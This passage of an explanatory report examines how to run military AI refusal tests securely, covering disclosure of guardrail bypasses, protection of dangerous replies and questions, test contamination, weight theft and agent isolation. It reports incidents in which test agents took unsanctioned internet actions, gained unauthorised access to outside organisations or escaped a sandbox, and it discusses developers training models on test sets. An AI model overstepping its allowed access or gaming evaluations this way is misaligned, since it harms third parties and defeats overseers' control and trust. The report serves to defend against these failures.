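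Some testers have standing consent to switch off providers' filters. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, can do so because it is a "trusted testing partner", according to its *Incident Report* (2026). A contractor without that status would need written permission for each test.

### Successful probes and dangerous replies

When a red team gets a model to help with something it should decline, anyone who reads the full finding can try the same method. The provider may need weeks to fix the weakness, and it can't fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Results about false refusals carry much less risk, because a report that a model declined a medic's question about a blast wound doesn't teach anyone how to misuse the model.

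Testers who find a way past a guardrail should tell the provider privately and give it time to respond. They can then publish the kind of weakness and how often it worked, without the wording of the prompts. Vals AI gave companies about two weeks with its targeting results. That is probably long enough to adjust a filter but may be too short to retrain a model.

A military customer may not want the provider to learn of a weakness the testers find. If an adversary's staff use the same commercial model, an intelligence agency could use a way past its guardrails until the provider fixed it. But the public would stay exposed in the meantime. The written scope should settle whether the contractor will tell the provider, or the contractor may have a duty to do so and an order from its customer not to.

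The replies need protection too. If a model answers 20 of 200 forbidden requests, two or three authorised people can read those 20 replies, while everyone else on the project sees only the labels. The testers should also run the judge model on their own machines, because a judge on another company's servers would receive every dangerous reply. They can download two of the judges that EdgeRunner compared, Gemma 3 27B and gpt-oss-120b.

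Testers can also limit the length of replies to forbidden requests, because the opening usually shows whether the model is helping. The limit makes the scores a little less reliable, since some models decline first and then help anyway.

Most tests should leave out requests for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A full answer about making a nerve agent would be dangerous in a contractor's files, and no medic needs one. But a medic may well need to recognise and treat nerve-agent poisoning. Testers should therefore exclude questions because of the help they ask for, not because of their subject, since rejecting questions by subject is the mistake the tests are meant to detect in the model.

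If an agency has to know whether a model would help someone make such weapons, specialists with the legal authority and secure premises should test that separately. *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a draft of voluntary guidelines from the American standards agency NIST, was open for comment until March 2025. It has one appendix on chemical and biological misuse and another on cyber misuse. The Federation of American Scientists praised the draft for recommending independent outside experts for red-teaming. Such experts are more likely to notice which replies are dangerous, but involving them also increases the number of people who have read those replies.

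Replies can still be harmful when the tests leave out mass-casualty weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, in a paper from the AI Now Institute, argue that concern about such weapons dominates the debate, while commercial models already pose underappreciated risks to civilians through military uses such as intelligence, surveillance and finding targets. Vals AI's results on the school in Minab give this argument some support. If a model works out where a named person lives, its reply should therefore get the same protection as one about explosives.

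### What the questions give away

A single question from a medic or a patrol leader reveals little, but a few hundred may show what an armed force expects to face and what it doesn't know. If 30 of 221 questions were about one type of mine, a reader could reasonably guess that the writers' units expected to meet it.

FitzGerald and colleagues keep their military test sets private, citing national security. But they ran many of the models through Amazon's cloud service and the interfaces of OpenAI, Google and xAI, so those companies' servers received questions that the public can't see. They list no interfaces run by Chinese companies, so the questions for DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models presumably stayed on American servers or EdgeRunner's own machines.

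Questions written to draw refusals may set off a provider's misuse monitoring, and the provider's staff might then read them. The testing agreement should therefore settle how long the provider may keep the questions, who may look at them and whether the provider may train on them. If the questions are too sensitive to share with the provider at all, the testers can use only models that run on a network they control.

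Writers can reduce the risk themselves by leaving out the names of units, places and current equipment, and by basing questions on published manuals, which an enemy can already read. Adding decoy questions on other subjects would make the unit's real interests harder to see. With three decoys for every real question, only a quarter of the list would reflect those interests, but the tester would pay for four times as many replies.

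### When outsiders can't see the questions

Keeping more of a test secret makes it harder for outsiders to check. EdgeRunner's main claim is that all 221 questions are legitimate and represent what soldiers commonly ask, but readers can't judge that from the totals.

As a compromise, EdgeRunner keeps the veterans' questions private and shares the subject set, the 1,047 questions that a language model wrote. FitzGerald and colleagues describe this set as available on request in one place but as publicly released in another. Either way, other researchers can use it to repeat the scoring method, but they can't tell from it whether the veterans chose fair questions.

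Releasing the variation set, which tracks the veterans' questions much more closely, would reveal most of what the company wants to hide.

The company also invites any member of the US military or civil service to request an audit of its data and methods. The invitation appears in a passage about its tests of military knowledge, but it probably covers the refusal questions too. These are sensible auditors, because someone who has served can tell whether a question is realistic. But an audit would help other readers only if the auditors published their conclusions. The offer also excludes allied forces, university researchers and the companies whose models did badly.

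EdgeRunner could reveal a little more while keeping most of its questions private. Suppose an outsider picked 20 of the 221 questions at random and the company published only those. If military readers found nothing wrong with any of them, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 14% of the full set was unsuitable, because a sample from a worse set would usually include at least one bad question (0.86 to the power of 20 is about 0.05). The company could also publish a digital fingerprint of the whole file, a short code that changes if anyone edits even a single character. An auditor could then confirm that nobody had swapped the questions.

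A neutral organisation could also hold the questions, run the models and publish the scores. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in July 2026 NIST launched a testbed that evaluates models on data withheld from developers. A military refusal test could use a similar arrangement, in which security-cleared staff with nothing to sell hold the veterans' questions.

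### When developers train on the test

If a full set of questions is published, developers may train on it. A developer might do this deliberately to impress a military buyer, or by accident if the questions and some good answers turn up in text it gathers from the internet. The model may then answer the medic's question when it is worded exactly as in the test, but still refuse when a real medic words it differently.

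Testers can detect this by splitting a set at random, publishing one half and keeping the other. For answer rates p₁ and p₂ on n₁ and n₂ questions, the margin of error on the difference is about

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂).

Suppose testers publish 110 of the veterans' questions and keep 111 private. If a new model answers 90% of the public questions and 50% of the private ones, the gap is 40 points with a margin of error of about 11, so the model has almost certainly learned the public questions. If it answers 60% and 50%, the gap is 10 points with a margin of about 13, so it could be due to chance. With a set this small, testers can therefore detect heavy training on the public questions but not a modest amount.

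Private reporting can spoil a test in the same way. If the testers give the provider every prompt the model failed on, the provider can train on them, and the model will score better next time even if it hasn't improved on other prompts. The testers should share enough examples for the provider to understand the weakness and save similar ones for the retest.

### Copies of an altered model

A provider can close the account of someone who misuses a model on its servers, but nobody can recall a stolen copy of the model's weights. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of a 20-billion-parameter model take up about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Copying them leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

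A thief might gain little from the missing refusals alone, since anyone with the skill can remove refusals from a downloadable model, and some models altered this way are already public. But EdgeRunner's altered model also has military knowledge from its training, and a theft would be even more serious if the training data included anything classified.

In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks in several steps. The agencies recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires and, where possible, using machines set up for a single test, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's official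 term for AI.) They also advise operators to watch for ways to copy a model's weights or run the model without monitoring.

Experiments to reduce a model's refusals can produce many copies that need guarding. FitzGerald and colleagues, for example, reported results for 24 versions of one model. Once a laboratory has chosen one version, it has little reason to keep the others. The main exception is after an incident, when the agencies recommend preserving weights that investigators may need.

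### Results that go out of date

A refusal rate describes one version of a model under one set of conditions. In RefusalBench, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 refused far more benign protein-design requests than Opus 4.6. A provider can also change a filter or the standing instructions without renaming the model. Testers should therefore record the exact version, the date, the settings and whether any filters were on, and test again after each update.

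Testers don't have to repeat the whole test for every new version of a model. They could keep a short set of 50 lawful and 50 forbidden requests, run it on each new version, and look at the requests where the model's behaviour has changed. Suppose the new version refuses 8 lawful requests that the old one answered, and answers 1 that the old one refused. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time (20 / 512), so the testers should run the full test again.

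The short set needs forbidden requests as well as lawful ones. If a buyer retested only the lawful requests, they could think the model had improved when it had become more willing to help with anything.

Official advice on monitoring AI systems in use is still at an early stage. NIST (2026) drew on three workshops and a literature review, and found repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident tracking. On a classified network, where the Pentagon has to approve changes to Claude, a test result should stay valid for longer, but any fault the test found will also persist for longer.

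### Tests that reach the real world

A tester who only sends questions and stores the replies is unlikely to affect anyone outside the laboratory. The danger is much greater when the model is an agent that can use software or a network. EdgeRunner already sells such an agent, WarClaw, so military refusal tests will probably have to cover agents as well.

AISI disclosed in August 2026 that agents in one of its tests took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes misconfigured tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. AISI and Anthropic were testing cyber skills, not military refusals, and both had left the usual filters off to see what the models could do.

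We can't estimate from these incidents how often a refusal test would go wrong. About 8% of AISI's runs were affected, compared with 6 of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed (0.004%). The causes are more informative, because a military tester could easily make the same mistakes.

AISI deliberately allowed internet access so its agents could download tools. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside supplier of its test environment had left a connection open, and nobody checked thoroughly enough to find it. AISI now requires a reason for any internet access, and Anthropic plans stricter checks on its suppliers. A military customer should ask its contractor for proof that the test environment has no open internet connection.

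The models' instructions also didn't make clear where the test ended. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if their instructions had said clearly which systems were in scope. AISI hadn't told its agents to avoid deceiving people, partly because it had been unclear that models with safety training needed such an instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led an agent to treat its task as impossible within the set limits. A written scope is therefore of little use unless the model's instructions include it and the task can be finished within those limits.

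Anthropic's models still had their trained refusals, and the company says its normal safeguards would have blocked what they did. A contractor testing an altered military model with the filters off would have even less protection, so it should isolate the test more strictly, preferably on a network with no outside connection. It can also give the agent simulated tools. For example, if a patrol leader's assistant tries to send a message, the software can record the attempt and return a made-up reply.

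Even careful isolation can fail. Days before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI reported that its models had broken out of a closed test environment through a previously unknown weakness and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Monitoring can limit the damage if someone watches the test as it runs. AISI stopped its test within about an hour of a security alert, but the agents' activity had begun three days earlier, and the alert came from general monitoring rather than anything designed for the test. Anthropic found its incidents in July by reviewing old records, and the earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything. A tester should decide beforehand who will warn outsiders, who may have no other way to find out.

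### Rules that nobody has to follow

The October practices cover much of this. They recommend, for instance, that an organisation start or resume a test only if its senior leaders accept the risk. But according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they concern what the agencies call a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. A model that gives a tester the dangerous answer they asked for has done as it was told, so the practices give refusal testers good advice about agents and networks but less about dangerous text.

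They also leave out the people affected, as the co-founder of a security company complains in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He counts roughly 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. His company may profit from that concern, but AISI's and Anthropic's reports support the basic point.

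NIST plans to update its main incident-response guidance and may add a section on misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. That section could cover both harmful replies and escaped agents.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon technology chief, objected to Anthropic's limits on military use, but he also said companies have a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful" about their models' "weaponization potential", according to Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026). He was speaking about cyberattacks at a Washington Post event on 4 June 2026, and gave Anthropic's Mythos as an example of a model that worried him. He said he thought the companies had all agreed to let the government spend 30 days examining such models.

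Michael's two positions are compatible if a model can be strict with strangers and helpful to soldiers, which requires separate versions or reliable control over who uses it. A 30-day examination could find weaknesses that the company missed, but like any test results, its findings would become outdated once the company updated the model.

In September Michael said he would rather hold companies responsible for unsafe products under existing law than regulate them in advance, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. Liability gives a company a good reason to be careful, but it applies only after the damage is done, and a court can't make leaked test questions secret again.

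West of the AI Now Institute argues that voluntary frameworks are insufficient when lives are at stake and the consequences for civilians are so serious. Her criticism is about military use in general, but it applies to testing too, since a contractor in a hurry can ignore all the October practices. An armed force can change that without waiting for a law by writing the practices into its testing contracts, inspecting the contractor's network and refusing to pay for a test that broke the rules. When its own staff do the testing, it would need a separate order to bind them.
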